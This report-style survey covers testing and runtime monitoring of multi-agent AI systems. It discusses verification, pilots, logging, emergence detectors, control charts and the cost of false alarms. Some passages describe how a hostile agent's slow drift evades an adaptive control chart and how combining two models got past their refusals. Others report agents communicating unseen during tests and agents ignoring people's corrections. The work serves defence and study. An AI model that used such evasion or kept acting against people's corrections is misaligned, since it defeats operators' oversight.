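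Engineers can prove something useful about an agent without proving anything about its language model, by verifying the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. Richard and colleagues describe designs in which engineers verify a policy before deployment, and software then checks each proposed action against it. For example, engineers might prove that no single payment over £100 can go through, whatever text the model generates. That guarantee holds even with a new prompt, a planted instruction or a different model, as long as the checking software stays the same.

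The amount of work involved used to be a strong objection to formal verification. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The effort required fell sharply in 2026, as language models became able to write many such proofs. Because a separate program can check the proofs, engineers do not have to trust the model that wrote them. It is now much more reasonable to ask a company to prove that its locks, permission checks and message protocols work, instead of only testing them.

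Engineers must still decide what to prove. They might prove, for example, that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That guarantee would be valuable, but it would not cover the race conditions that trouble multi-agent systems, because a single-threaded program does only one thing at a time. Richard and colleagues point out that a goal in ordinary language is less specific than anything one can prove. For example, engineers could not prove that a system settles claims fairly, though they might be able to prove that it never pays the same claim twice.

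The model also has to include the relevant ways that programs affect each other. If it had left out the server's temperature, a proof about the programs that cooled the server and distributed its work would not have revealed their conflict.

### Rehearsal and gradual release

Simulation can reveal some of those missing connections because it lets the actual agents interact. In the simulations that Reid and colleagues describe, the surroundings are artificial, but the agents have the same models, instructions and tools they will have in use. Testers can cut off access to a tool, introduce a malfunctioning agent, or add agents until the system's behaviour changes abruptly.

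Testing the assembled system this way is important even if every part has passed its own tests. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker tried to get unsafe outputs from two models. Each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but the attacker succeeded 43% of the time by combining them.

Short simulations miss behaviour that develops as agents adapt to one another, and simulations with a simplified set of tools may hide an agent's inability to choose among many. Adding detail does not necessarily solve these problems, because a simulated insurance company can look very realistic without matching the particular company that will use the agents.

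For these reasons, Reid and colleagues consider testing before deployment insufficient on its own. They recommend starting with simple simulations, then moving to a realistic but isolated copy of the system, a small pilot with real users, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results at one stage contradict those from the stage before, the team should find out why before going further.

A pilot can reveal patterns that are too rare to show up in a laboratory test. Suppose a service with a million daily interactions first opens to 1% of its traffic. A harmful pattern that occurs once in 100,000 interactions would then appear about once every ten days. A 30-day pilot would have a 95% chance of producing it at least once and would cause three harmful incidents on average, compared with 300 at full service over the same period.

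The calculation assumes that the pattern is equally common at every scale. But Floyd and Jacobson's routers could stay unsynchronised in a small network and synchronise in a larger one, and Waymo's requests for human help had caused no crisis in smaller power cuts. A pilot may also have more human supervision than the final service, which Reid and colleagues warn can hide coordination problems until the supervision is reduced.

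### Missing requirements, updates and strangers

All these methods depend on somebody recognising a bad result. *Autonomics* (2019) concludes that it appears impossible to detect unexpected behaviour automatically without adequately specifying what "unexpected" means. Yet *How to Extend the Abstraction Refinement Model for Systems with Emergent Behavior?* (2022) notes that a standard method of developing software, refining requirements step by step into code, assumes the requirements are complete from the start.

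Written requirements can also be wrong. Winikoff gives the example of a delivery system that must "eventually" deliver every package. This requirement is too weak, because a delivery in ten years would satisfy it, and also too strong, because the delivery may be impossible if a key bridge is closed. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (2026) similarly reports that logical formulas for rovers often accept behaviour that nobody wants. Broad measures, such as the number of survivors rescued, can catch some of what the formulas miss, as can people who watch simulations for anything odd.

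Even good test results go out of date when agents change. Reid and colleagues advise testers to treat an agent as a new one if its instructions change or it gains a tool, because the behaviour of a group can be very sensitive to small changes. If ten agents each change once a month, the system changes about every three days, which is too often to run a 30-day pilot after each change. Engineers therefore have to decide which changes need a full test, with limited evidence about which ones are harmless.

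An agent that keeps a memory can change even if nobody edits it. Richard and colleagues imagine a naval system that maintains a picture of the surrounding sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with real observations, and the incoming officer cannot tell them apart. The software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test, even though the system now acts on information that was absent from the original test. Richard and colleagues recommend setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming a person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

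Testing is harder when some agents come from other organisations. Reid and colleagues' 2025 advice is for systems in which one organisation controls every agent. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a country connects its own system to a military coalition's network, which immediately makes the list of tested components out of date. An insurance company's help desk has the same problem whenever a customer sends a personal agent.

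The company can test its agents against a variety of stand-ins for outside agents, including evolved hostile ones. It can also prove limits that hold whatever an outside agent does, such as a rule that its own agent stops after 20 messages. But it cannot prove that a negotiation will end in agreement, or that a thousand customers' agents will not all make contact at nine on Monday morning, because both depend on programs it has never seen.

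## Detecting harmful patterns while the system runs

A company that cannot prove in advance how its customers' agents will behave can still monitor them while they run. To notice a harmful pattern in time, it needs a record of how the agents affect one another and a way to tell the pattern from normal activity.

### What to record

Developers usually record an agent system's activity as traces, each covering everything the system did to handle one request. A trace consists of spans, each of which describes one operation, such as a call to a language model or a tool. The span includes the operation's start and end times and identifies the operation that started it. An engineer can follow these links to establish, for example, that an orchestrator called a records agent, which then opened a medical file. Many developers produce spans with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that gives different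 programs a common format.

Links between calls do not capture every influence. One insurance agent may edit a claim summary at ten o'clock and another may read it at noon, without either calling the other. To connect the two, the record has to include which version of the summary each agent read or wrote. Different events therefore need different details:

| Event | What to record | What it can reveal |
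|---|---|---|
| Message | sender, receiver, case number, full text | claims that circle, doubts that vanish from a summary |
| Tool call | request, result, time taken, cost | repeated work, excessive retries |
| Change to shared data | version read, version written, agent responsible | overwritten work, poisoned memory |
| Delegation | person who started the task, permissions passed on | actions the user never authorised |
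| Wait for a shared resource | queue length, waiting time | growing overload |

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that existing tools record each agent's own activity well but interactions between agents less consistently. Even detailed logs from both agents in an exchange may not show how their entries are connected. In a hypothetical example from Nguyen and colleagues, four agents assess a mortgage application and each keeps a thorough log in its own database. When a regulator asks how the company reached its decision, investigators struggle to reconstruct the steps because no entry refers to the entry in another database that led to it. Engineers can easily add such references when they design the logs, but not to events the system has already logged.

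Engineers can build the recording into the agents' own software or observe the agents from outside. AgentSight, one of the tools in the review, observes from outside, using probes in the operating system to record exchanges with the language model and their effects on the machine. This also works for software that the engineers cannot modify, but they have to work out which agent's task each event belonged to. With either approach, the traces contain whatever the agents handled, including medical files, so the company has to protect the traces as carefully as the originals.

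### Why every department reports normal

Even complete records are of little use if separate teams each analyse only their own part. Nguyen and colleagues describe a company with 45 customer-service agents, 15 each in general support, technical support and account management. Each department has its own monitoring system. A customer writes that the service isn't working and that the company is still charging for it. General support passes the case to technical support, which traces the trouble to a billing error and passes it to account management. Account management finds that it can't correct the bill until the service is restored, so it sends the case back to technical support. Agents handle each such case five times instead of once or twice, and it takes 23 minutes instead of seven.

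In the scenario, 8,100 of the company's 45,000 weekly contacts (18%) circle in this way. General support's monitor shows only that the share of cases going to technical support has risen from 12% to 13%, 1.1 standard deviations above normal. In technical support, the share going to senior specialists has risen from 18% to 19%, or 1.3 standard deviations. Both are below the alarm threshold of 2 standard deviations, so each department reports normal operations. A monitor with data from all three departments would show a deviation of 4.2 standard deviations.

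This scenario is illustrative. Nguyen and colleagues name no company or dataset, and they call the pooled detection hypothetical. The numbers are also inconsistent. All 8,100 circling cases pass from general support to technical support, but 13% of 45,000 contacts is only 5,850. A loop that large would have raised the local figures by much more than one percentage point, and somebody would probably have noticed.

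The mechanism is sound, though, as a simpler example shows. Suppose technical support sends 1,000 cases a day to billing, and billing sends 1,000 cases a day to technical support. On a good day these are 2,000 different cases, each transferred once. On a bad day they are only 500 cases, each transferred four times. Each department sends and receives the same number of cases on both days, and the total is 2,000 transfers either way. The difference appears only when somebody sorts the transfers by case number. An alert for any case that returns to a department it has already left would then find the loop without any statistics.

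Pooling the counts does help when a problem slightly raises every agent's figures. Suppose each of 45 agents handles 1,000 cases a week and normally passes on 19% of them, and the share then rises to 20% everywhere. If the cases are independent, the standard error, which measures how far a share typically strays by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the usual share and $n$ is the number of cases. For one agent it is about 1.24 percentage points, so a rise of one point is 0.8 standard errors, which nobody would investigate. For all 45,000 cases together it is about 0.18 points, and the same rise is 5.4 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

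But the agents' figures may not vary independently. If a monthly billing run moves all 45 agents' shares up and down together by about a percentage point, a one-point rise is normal no matter how many cases the company pools. The alarm limit therefore has to account for how much the pooled figure has varied from week to week, as well as the standard error.

Pooling is also limited to a single organisation. Reid and colleagues describe a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which a company has full records of its own agents but cannot observe the wider patterns those agents are part of. They recommend requiring all participants to share incident reports. These reports can warn other companies about a failure that has already surfaced somewhere, but they are less useful for detecting one as it develops.

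### Measuring how much the agents interact

A monitor that detects only known loops will miss new problems, so some researchers have looked for general signs that a group of agents has started to behave as a whole. The subtraction method, which isolates the states that agents reach only by interacting, took about an hour for ten simulated birds. Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, tried to find such states faster by measuring how strongly the agents interact at each moment.

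Their distance measure adds up how far each bird is from its nearest neighbour. If the total at time $t$ is $D(t)$, and $D_{min}$ and $D_{max}$ are the lowest and highest totals in the run, the degree of interaction is

$$D'(t) = 1 - \frac{D(t)-D_{min}}{D_{max}-D_{min}}$$

The result is 1 when the birds are most tightly packed and 0 when they are most spread out. A second measure counts the birds that are adjusting to a neighbour and rescales the count in the same way. An engineer would then examine only the states with high scores.

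Both measures are fast enough for simulations with thousands of birds, but they can disagree. In a simulation with 64 birds, the distance measure gave 36 of 249 states a score of at least 0.8, and the counting measure gave 49 states such a score. With 4,096 birds, the distance measure scored 442 of 4,868 states that high, and the counting measure 2,583. An engineer examining all the high-scoring states in the larger simulation would have to check about 9% of states with the distance measure and more than half with the counting measure. Szabo and colleagues left the measures' accuracy to later work, so these results do not show which is better.

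Neither measure, as defined, can raise an alarm during a run, because the formula needs the lowest and highest values from the whole run. Both also assume direct contact, so they would miss agents that affect each other through a shared queue or a server's temperature. A high score does not mean anything is wrong, since agents that cooperate well also interact a lot.

A third method, which can work while the system is running, compares the agents' interactions with a recorded example of the behaviour of interest. *An Architecture for Identifying Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems* (Birdsey and Szabo, 2014) describes a program that draws a graph of the interactions every few steps. Each agent is a point, and each line between two agents is labelled with the number of times they interacted. The program moves agents closer to those they interacted with most, then measures how much the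 resulting shape differs from a reference graph recorded when the behaviour was present. It recognised flocking among 50 birds using a flock of 20 as the reference.

The same approach could recognise a claim circling between two departments by the heavy traffic between them, if the company had kept a graph from an earlier loop. It is less suited to a pattern that nobody has recorded. Birdsey and Szabo tested it only on simulated birds.

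### Letting the agents raise the alarm

All these measures need somebody who can observe every agent. *Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems* (O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke, 2017) proposes a method called DETect for systems where nobody can. It relies on the effect that a system-wide pattern has on individual agents. A driver in a traffic jam cannot see the whole jam, but can tell that their speed now depends on the car in front.

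Each agent runs the same procedure. The agent uses statistics to choose which properties of itself and its surroundings to follow, such as its own speed and its number of neighbours, and then tracks how those properties are related. If the relationship changes significantly, the agent exchanges messages with its neighbours to check whether enough of them have detected a similar change at the same time. If so, the agents conclude that an emergent pattern has formed or dissolved and raise an alarm.

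In the thesis behind DETect, *Decentralised detection of emergence in complex adaptive systems* (2016), O'Toole tested the method on simulations of flocking birds, pedestrians walking in opposite directions, and road traffic. DETect detected the pattern's formation in all three, but its disappearance only in the pedestrian and traffic simulations. *A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection* (Chen, Du and Wang, 2024) reports that the original evaluation checked whether agents raised more alarms while the pattern was present than while it was absent. A method can pass that test even if many of its alarms come too late to be useful.

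Chen and colleagues ran the published DETect code on the same three kinds of simulation and required each alarm to come close to the moment of change. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real changes that the method detects):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

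A perfect detector scores 1. DETect scored 0.49 for the birds, 0.21 for the pedestrians and 0.35 for the traffic.

Chen and colleagues' own method scored 0.78, 0.94 and 0.39. It divides the area into regions and adds up the agents' warnings in each, so the central monitor can learn what a spreading jam looks like on a map, whereas DETect only counts the warnings. The newer method's agents also learn more complicated relationships than the straight lines DETect fits. Both methods did poorly on traffic, where the newer one improved only slightly on DETect. This was the most realistic of the three tests, with 2,522 simulated cars following routes based on real journeys through Manhattan.

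Decentralised detection could suit agents from different companies, because each agent would share only a warning score rather than its private data. However, it depends on agents reporting honestly, which a company cannot assume of agents it does not control. Both methods detect any large change in collective behaviour, so someone still has to decide whether the change is harmful.

### Control charts that follow the system as it changes

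Another way to detect change is to compare the system with its own past. In a 1931 book on manufacturing, Walter Shewhart described the control chart, which plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it strays too far from its usual value. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapted the idea to language-model agents.

Their monitor regularly puts the same questions to every agent and converts the answers into lists of numbers, so that similar answers are close together. It then compares the whole group's answers at each time with those at every other time, and summarises the group's state at time $t$ as a single number, $S_t$. The monitor raises an alarm when

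$$|S_t - \mu_t| > k\,\sigma_t$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and standard deviation of $S$ over a reference period, and $k$ sets how far the number may stray.

The reference period used to set the chart's limits affects how often it raises false alarms. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, five agents using GPT-4o-mini exchanged answers to 50 questions, including ten whose correct answers changed over time, such as those about the weather. When the limits were fixed early in the run, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned the new answers. Most of these alarms disappeared when the chart recalculated its limits from the latest 200 steps.

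But the same flexibility can hide a gradual attack. Helm and colleagues made one agent give a planted answer with a probability that rose to 75%. The chart clearly detected the change when the probability rose over ten steps. When it rose over 800 steps, the limits moved too, so the measurement stayed mostly within them while the honest agents' accuracy slowly declined. They repeated the test 100 times for each type of attack, replacing the language model with a simple program to save money. At the least sensitive setting, the slow attack was nearly indistinguishable from no attack.

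Suppose a measurement has random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and also rises steadily by $0.01\sigma$ per step. The average of the previous 200 steps stays about $1\sigma$ behind the current value, so a chart with limits $3\sigma$ either side of that average rarely raises an alarm. After 1,000 steps the measurement has risen $10\sigma$ from where it started. It would have crossed limits fixed $3\sigma$ either side of its starting value after about 300 steps.

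A sudden change can also be missed if nobody responds to the first alarms, because the chart treats the changed behaviour as normal once it fills the 200-step window. Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough hostile agents can always shift the group by some amount without noticeably raising the alarm rate. They conjecture that no monitor can both allow all legitimate learning and detect every slow attack.

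The conjecture assumes that the monitor has no other information about which changes are legitimate, but an operator often has some. The answers to 40 of the 50 questions never changed, so a fixed accuracy limit for those questions would not need to allow for new facts. An insurance company could set a similar limit for old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. An attacker could still try to corrupt only the answers the company does not check.

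The method needs adjusting for live use because the program in the simulation calculated $S_t$ with data from the entire run, including later steps. A live monitor would have to set the scale using data from an early period, and an attacker already active then could distort it.

### Repeated cycles and silent failures

Charts of the whole system may not reveal that a few tasks are going wrong, so engineers can also examine each trace. The easiest sign to look for is repetition, but not all repetition is bad. An agent that fetches share prices for five companies has to call the same tool five times. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes productive cycles, in which each step adds something, from bad cycles, which only regenerate information the agents already have.

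Their detector works in two stages. It first lists a task's operations in order and counts how often each sequence of operations appears. If $w(s)$ is the count for sequence $s$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the counts for all sequences in that trace, the detector marks the trace as suspicious when

$$w(s) > \mu + 0.5\sigma$$

for any sequence. It then compares the text of outputs that came from the same parent operation. If two of them are nearly the same in meaning, the detector reports a bad cycle.

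George and colleagues tested the detector on a stock-market assistant they built, with a supervisor and two other agents. They collected 1,575 traces, of which 57 contained bad cycles. Counting sequences alone found about 50 of these but also raised about 115 false alarms. Comparing text alone found 52 but raised 267 false alarms, many because tables of daily share prices look alike even for different companies. The two stages together found 49 and raised about 30 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.72. These results use the thresholds that worked best on the same traces, so the detector may do worse on new ones.

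Many failures involve no cycle and no error message. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, trained several detectors on two purpose-built applications, a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. They reduced each trace to 16 features, including the number of steps, the tokens used and the time taken. The best detector, trained on traces labelled normal or anomalous, classified 98% of the test traces correctly for one application and 95% for the other. A detector trained only on normal traces reached 96% and 90%, which is encouraging because companies have plenty of normal traces and few labelled failures.

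These scores are less impressive than they look because the detector could do well partly by learning the labelling rule. Pathak and colleagues labelled a trace as anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once, and the features include the number of steps and tool calls in the trace. By this rule, about a third of the stock-market traces contained cycles, but in George and colleagues' very similar application, people judged fewer than 4% of traces to contain a bad cycle.

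The anomalies that the best detector missed were mostly short traces in which an agent chose the wrong tool or colleague. Pathak and colleagues also count answers that leave out something the user asked for as silent failures, but their labels do not cover these omissions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the shape of a trace, because it looks like ordinary text and tool use.

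An alternative is to have another language model read the trace and judge whether the work succeeded. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites a test of this by Advani on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with five models as judges and five ways of instructing them. The score was the chance that a judge rated a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and no combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65.

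*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks working on security-related tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one in six. Some began as an omission at one stage and passed through the later stages, so a checker at the end may receive work that looks complete.

### False alarms in a live service

A detector that does well in a test can still overwhelm the people who use it, because harmful patterns are much rarer in a live service than in most test collections. Suppose ten harmful patterns occur in a million interactions. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless interactions will find about ten real patterns and raise about 1,000 false alarms:

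$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{all alarms}} = \frac{9.9}{9.9+1{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

If the service handles a million interactions a day and each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all. The staff may well start dismissing alarms without reading them, as people do with approval requests.

The detectors tested on traces would produce even more false alarms at this scale. The published precision and recall make it possible to estimate how many:

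| Detector | Bad cases caught | Normal cases wrongly flagged | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical example | 99% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Pathak and colleagues, stock market | 97% | 0.4% | about 3,700 |
| George and colleagues, two stages | 86% | 2% | about 20,000 |
| Pathak and colleagues, research writing | 99% | 12% | about 120,000 |

These estimates are rough, because the 0.4% comes from one false alarm among about 270 normal traces and the 12% from six among about 49. Still, they show that an accuracy of 95% is a poor guide to a detector's usefulness. More than 60% of the traces in Pathak and colleagues' collections were anomalous, so false alarms had few chances to occur.

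A second check can reduce the number of false alarms, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false alarms in the hypothetical example and missed almost none of the real patterns, about ten false alarms would remain. In George and colleagues' test, comparing the text removed about three-quarters of the false alarms from the first stage and lost one real cycle. This is a useful improvement, but far less than the 99% reduction in the example.

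Operators can also run fewer tests. Charting one system-wide measure every minute involves 1,440 tests a day instead of a million. If the readings vary independently and follow a bell curve, limits at three standard deviations produce about four false alarms a day. Such a chart is a sensible way to detect overload or a jam, which affects many users at once. It would not reveal ten bad interactions in a million, so a company worried about rare but serious leaks still has to examine individual traces or block the leaks with fixed rules.

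All the evidence on the accuracy of the methods above comes from tests outside live services. Szabo, Birdsey, O'Toole, Chen, Helm and their colleagues used simulations, while the teams of George and Pathak used real language models in applications they had built themselves. Chen and colleagues knew of no benchmark for detecting emergence that consisted entirely of real-world data. Making one would require recording every agent over a long period and understanding the emergent behaviour well enough to mark when it began and ended.

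Companies already use simpler monitors. George and colleagues mention Datadog and Langfuse, whose products flag unusual values in measures such as response times and token use but do not check for repeated work. Waymo's alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals similarly tracks a system-wide measure of a known problem.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied silent failures in a deployed agent system, and emphasised how long each failure went undetected and who eventually noticed it. Any operator could record both after every incident. If customers usually notice failures before monitoring detects them, the company is tracking the wrong measures or has set its alarm limits too loosely.

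### Finding the agent and the step

An alarm shows that something is wrong, but not where it started. Researchers treat finding the source as a separate problem, called failure attribution. The 2025 benchmark *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether a method can identify the agent responsible for a failed task and the step at which the work went wrong. The step is much harder to guess. In a task with four agents and 40 steps, a random guess has a one in four chance of naming the right agent and a one in 40 chance of naming the right step.

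The failure may also surface far from its cause. In the flood claim example, the wrong action appears in the log of the third agent, which approved the payment, but the second agent caused the error by leaving the unopened annex out of its summary. An investigator who had only the third agent's records would blame the wrong agent.

An engineer can check a suspected cause by changing that step and rerunning the task from there. If restoring the doubt leads the third agent to request the annex, the summary probably mattered. But language models can respond differently each time, so one successful rerun proves little. If the task succeeds in 30% of reruns without the change and 60% with it, the engineer needs about 40 reruns of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The engineer must also run them in an isolated copy of the system to avoid approving the payment again.

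Several automated tools now try to trace failures to their source. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) cites AgenTracer, which tries to identify the agent that caused a failure; GraphTracer, which uses a graph to trace failures in long research tasks; and DoVer, which debugs by intervening in the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* studies a detector that compares each step with a reference built only from successful runs. This detector does not need many labelled failures, but it may flag an unusual step that is a sensible response to an unusual claim.

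System-wide monitors offer limited help in tracing a change to a particular agent. Helm and colleagues' control chart does not do this. They suggest keeping a chart for each agent, but more charts produce more false alarms. If 45 agents each have a chart with limits at three standard deviations, and the charts vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm at any given reading is about 11%.

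Emergent failures can be especially hard to diagnose because there may be no single agent at fault. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) separates faults within an agent from faults between agents, and observes that failures of overall planning often cannot be attributed to one faulty agent. For example, if a sorting agent and an assessing agent keep passing an unclear claim back and forth, changing either agent's rule would stop the loop. A tool that has to name one faulty agent will choose between them more or less arbitrarily, and the engineers may then change an agent that was following a sensible rule. It would be more useful for the tool to identify both rules and the messages that connect them, so that the engineers can decide which rule is easier to change.

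## Should detection be a core engineering task?

Monitoring costs money, and the detectors that researchers have tested would raise many false alarms in a busy service, so an operator could reasonably spend the money on something else. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023), a study of Microsoft's cloud services, found that service owners often wrote a monitor only after an incident. If detection were a core task, engineers would write down before launch which system-wide patterns must raise an alarm and how quickly, design the logs and stop controls to match, and budget for the people who respond.

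The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. Harmful patterns that come from the interaction of agents occur in deployed systems.
2. Engineers cannot exclude all of them before release.
3. Checks on individual agents and complaints from users reveal them late.
4. Earlier detection reduces the harm at a cost the operator can bear.

If all four are true of a system, detection belongs in its requirements, design and budget from the start. They are truer of some systems than others, and the evidence is weakest on whether earlier detection is worth its cost.

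### How common are these failures?

Amazon's address outage and Waymo's queue for human help show that these failures happen in live services, but it is less clear that they threaten a typical company. Among the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026, customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time. A router agent passed the query and the full original context to a specialist agent and took no further part, so the agents had few chances to misunderstand each other.

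Such a company may still run hundreds of copies of the pair, and the copies share resources. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that share a daily pool of credits for an outside service. No agent has a reason to limit its requests, so the team uses up the credits early and every task stalls, including those of agents that made few requests.

Some harmful patterns cause no trouble for the systems' operators. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and others of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing programs, with drivers paying the higher prices. The programs had no channel for communicating with one another, but a program can learn from prices alone that rivals match its cuts and often follow its increases.

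Nobody knows how common such failures are. Public databases of AI incidents mostly cover failures that have already caused visible harm, and companies worried about their reputations have little reason to report the rest. The case for detection therefore applies to systems whose agents are known to affect one another. To find out whether it has such a system, a company has to look for resources and files that its agents share.

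### What prevention leaves over

Testing cannot rule out every harmful pattern, because some are too rare to appear in tests and others depend on outside agents that the testers have never seen. Engineers cannot rule out every fault in a lift either, yet people still use lifts. Whether a multi-agent system is acceptable to use depends on how serious the remaining patterns could be.

A company can reduce the remaining risk by giving its agents very little freedom. According to Reid and colleagues, many agents never get past the experimental phase because risk assessors will not approve a system whose possible actions nobody can list. The usual solution is to restrict the agent until somebody can list them. An agent that can only turn claim forms into table rows probably needs little more than ordinary server monitoring, but the restriction also rules out most other uses.

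Restrictions can also become inadequate as an agent's environment changes. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents. Six months later it competes with dozens for the same scarce slots, and the test results no longer apply, even if its owner has changed nothing.

Limits also protect only against harms that somebody has anticipated. A cap on payments, for example, won't stop claims from circling between departments. This premise is therefore strongest for agents that have some freedom and work in changing environments, and it gives a company with a narrow, fixed process little reason to build special detectors.

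### How late do people notice?

Most of the available figures on detection come from ordinary cloud services. Ganatra and colleagues found that automatic monitors had detected 96.7% of the incidents recorded at 306 Microsoft services in 2022. If existing monitors already catch nearly all incidents, a separate effort to detect harmful interactions seems unnecessary.

That figure, however, covers all recorded incidents, including low-priority ones that some monitors raised continually. It also doesn't separate monitors that caught the first symptom from those that raised an alarm after the trouble had spread. Ganatra and colleagues studied missed incidents by examining 579 improvements to monitoring that engineers had made after incidents serious enough for a written review. In more than 40% of cases, there was no relevant monitor. In another 30%, a monitor existed but had faulty logic or lacked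 the necessary data. About 27% of the missed incidents caused outages or affected customers. Microsoft's summary of the research, *Intelligent monitoring*, also mentions bugs in the monitors and inadequate documentation.

Monitors detected a smaller share of incidents in newer kinds of service. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between 2020 and 2024 with incidents in its other cloud services. People reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others, and monitors detected the rest. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Users were often the first to report bad answers, because the service had returned them without raising an error.

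Neither study separates emergent failures from other kinds, and most of the incidents probably had nothing to do with interacting agents. The studies do show that monitors built for familiar failures can miss unfamiliar ones, which people then have to notice. According to Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's agents began communicating with one another during internal tests in 2026, and the staff handling an early incident did not know about it. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that other staff had seen signs of the communication in the preceding weeks and let the tests continue.

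### What an earlier alarm is worth

An earlier alarm reduces harm only if somebody can act on it. Suppose a company has $n$ harmful incidents a year, each causing $h$ pounds of harm per hour, and a monitor reveals each incident $\Delta t$ hours sooner than complaints would. Let $q$ be the share of incidents in which somebody can use the extra time to stop the harm. If the monitor costs $M$ a year, and staff have to check $F$ false alarms a year at a cost of $c$ each, the monitor is worth having when

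$$n\,q\,h\,\Delta t > M + Fc$$

Suppose that four times a year, an insurance company's agents start passing claims around in a loop, which costs £2,000 an hour. Complaints reveal the problem after 12 hours, while a monitor would detect it after one. If staff can act on three of the four alarms, the monitor saves £66,000 a year. If it costs £30,000 a year to run and raises 300 false alarms that cost £40 each to check, the total cost is £42,000, so the company gains £24,000. But if the alarms usually come at night, when nobody is on duty, and staff can act on only one of the four, the saving falls to £22,000 and the monitor loses money. It also loses money if staff can act on three of the four but false alarms rise to 1,000.

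The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, as it does when claims circle. But an alarm a minute after a medical file leaks cannot undo that leak, although it may prevent the next one. An overload can leave too little time for people to respond. In the earlier example of a server that normally received 700 requests per second, clients began to give up four seconds into the surge, so only an automatic response could have been fast enough.

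Limited evidence suggests that monitors shorten real incidents. Chen and colleagues found that Microsoft's engineers resolved AI incidents faster when a monitor had detected them, but this is only a correlation. Monitors may be better at catching familiar problems, which may be quicker to fix. Their alerts also often link to a troubleshooting guide, which would help just as much if a customer had reported the problem. Microsoft published the times only in relative units, so outsiders cannot convert the difference into hours or money.

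Late detection also only partly explains why the AI incidents lasted longer. On average they took about 1.7 times as long to resolve as incidents in other services, and the gap remained when Chen and colleagues compared only incidents that monitors had detected. Of the serious AI incidents, 19.7% ended because the service recovered by itself, so an earlier alarm would probably have made little difference to them.

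False alarms look manageable for simple monitors. About 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in the AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. A detector of rare interactions could easily raise a hundred false alarms for every real one. Microsoft's monitors raise proportionally fewer because they can look for large changes, such as more than 4% of calls failing within an hour. Even so, in a few of the services that Ganatra and colleagues studied, more than half of the monitors raised alarms that engineers investigated less than 10% of the time.

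Earlier detection is therefore probably worthwhile when a failure lasts for hours, affects many users and has a known remedy. There is not yet comparable evidence that it is worthwhile for rare patterns that only a sensitive detector would find.

### Who can see the problem and who can stop it

The share of alarms that lead to useful action depends partly on who controls the agents. In their August 2026 report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that all the interacting agents have in common:

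| Tier | Who can observe the whole system | Who can stop a harmful pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation runs every agent | that organisation | that organisation |
| Federated: several organisations accept common rules | a shared platform, if members agree to supply data | each member for its own agents; the platform, if the rules allow it |
| Open: no common authority | nobody | each organisation for its own agents only |

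The case for detection is strongest in the singular tier, where an operator can connect all its logs and stop any agent. But an operator with this power may still not use it in time. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents treated as evidence that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The search ended only when a person stepped in to stop it.

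In the federated tier, the organisation that notices a problem may not be able to stop it. Suppose several insurers sell through one marketplace, where customers' agents look for the cheapest policy. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and thousands of agents switch to it at once. It raises its price as demand rises, and they all move to the next insurer, which does the same. Each insurer can see a surge in its own orders, but only the marketplace can see customers moving from insurer to insurer. Reid and colleagues suggest that a shared platform could monitor such switching and automatically slow or pause transactions.

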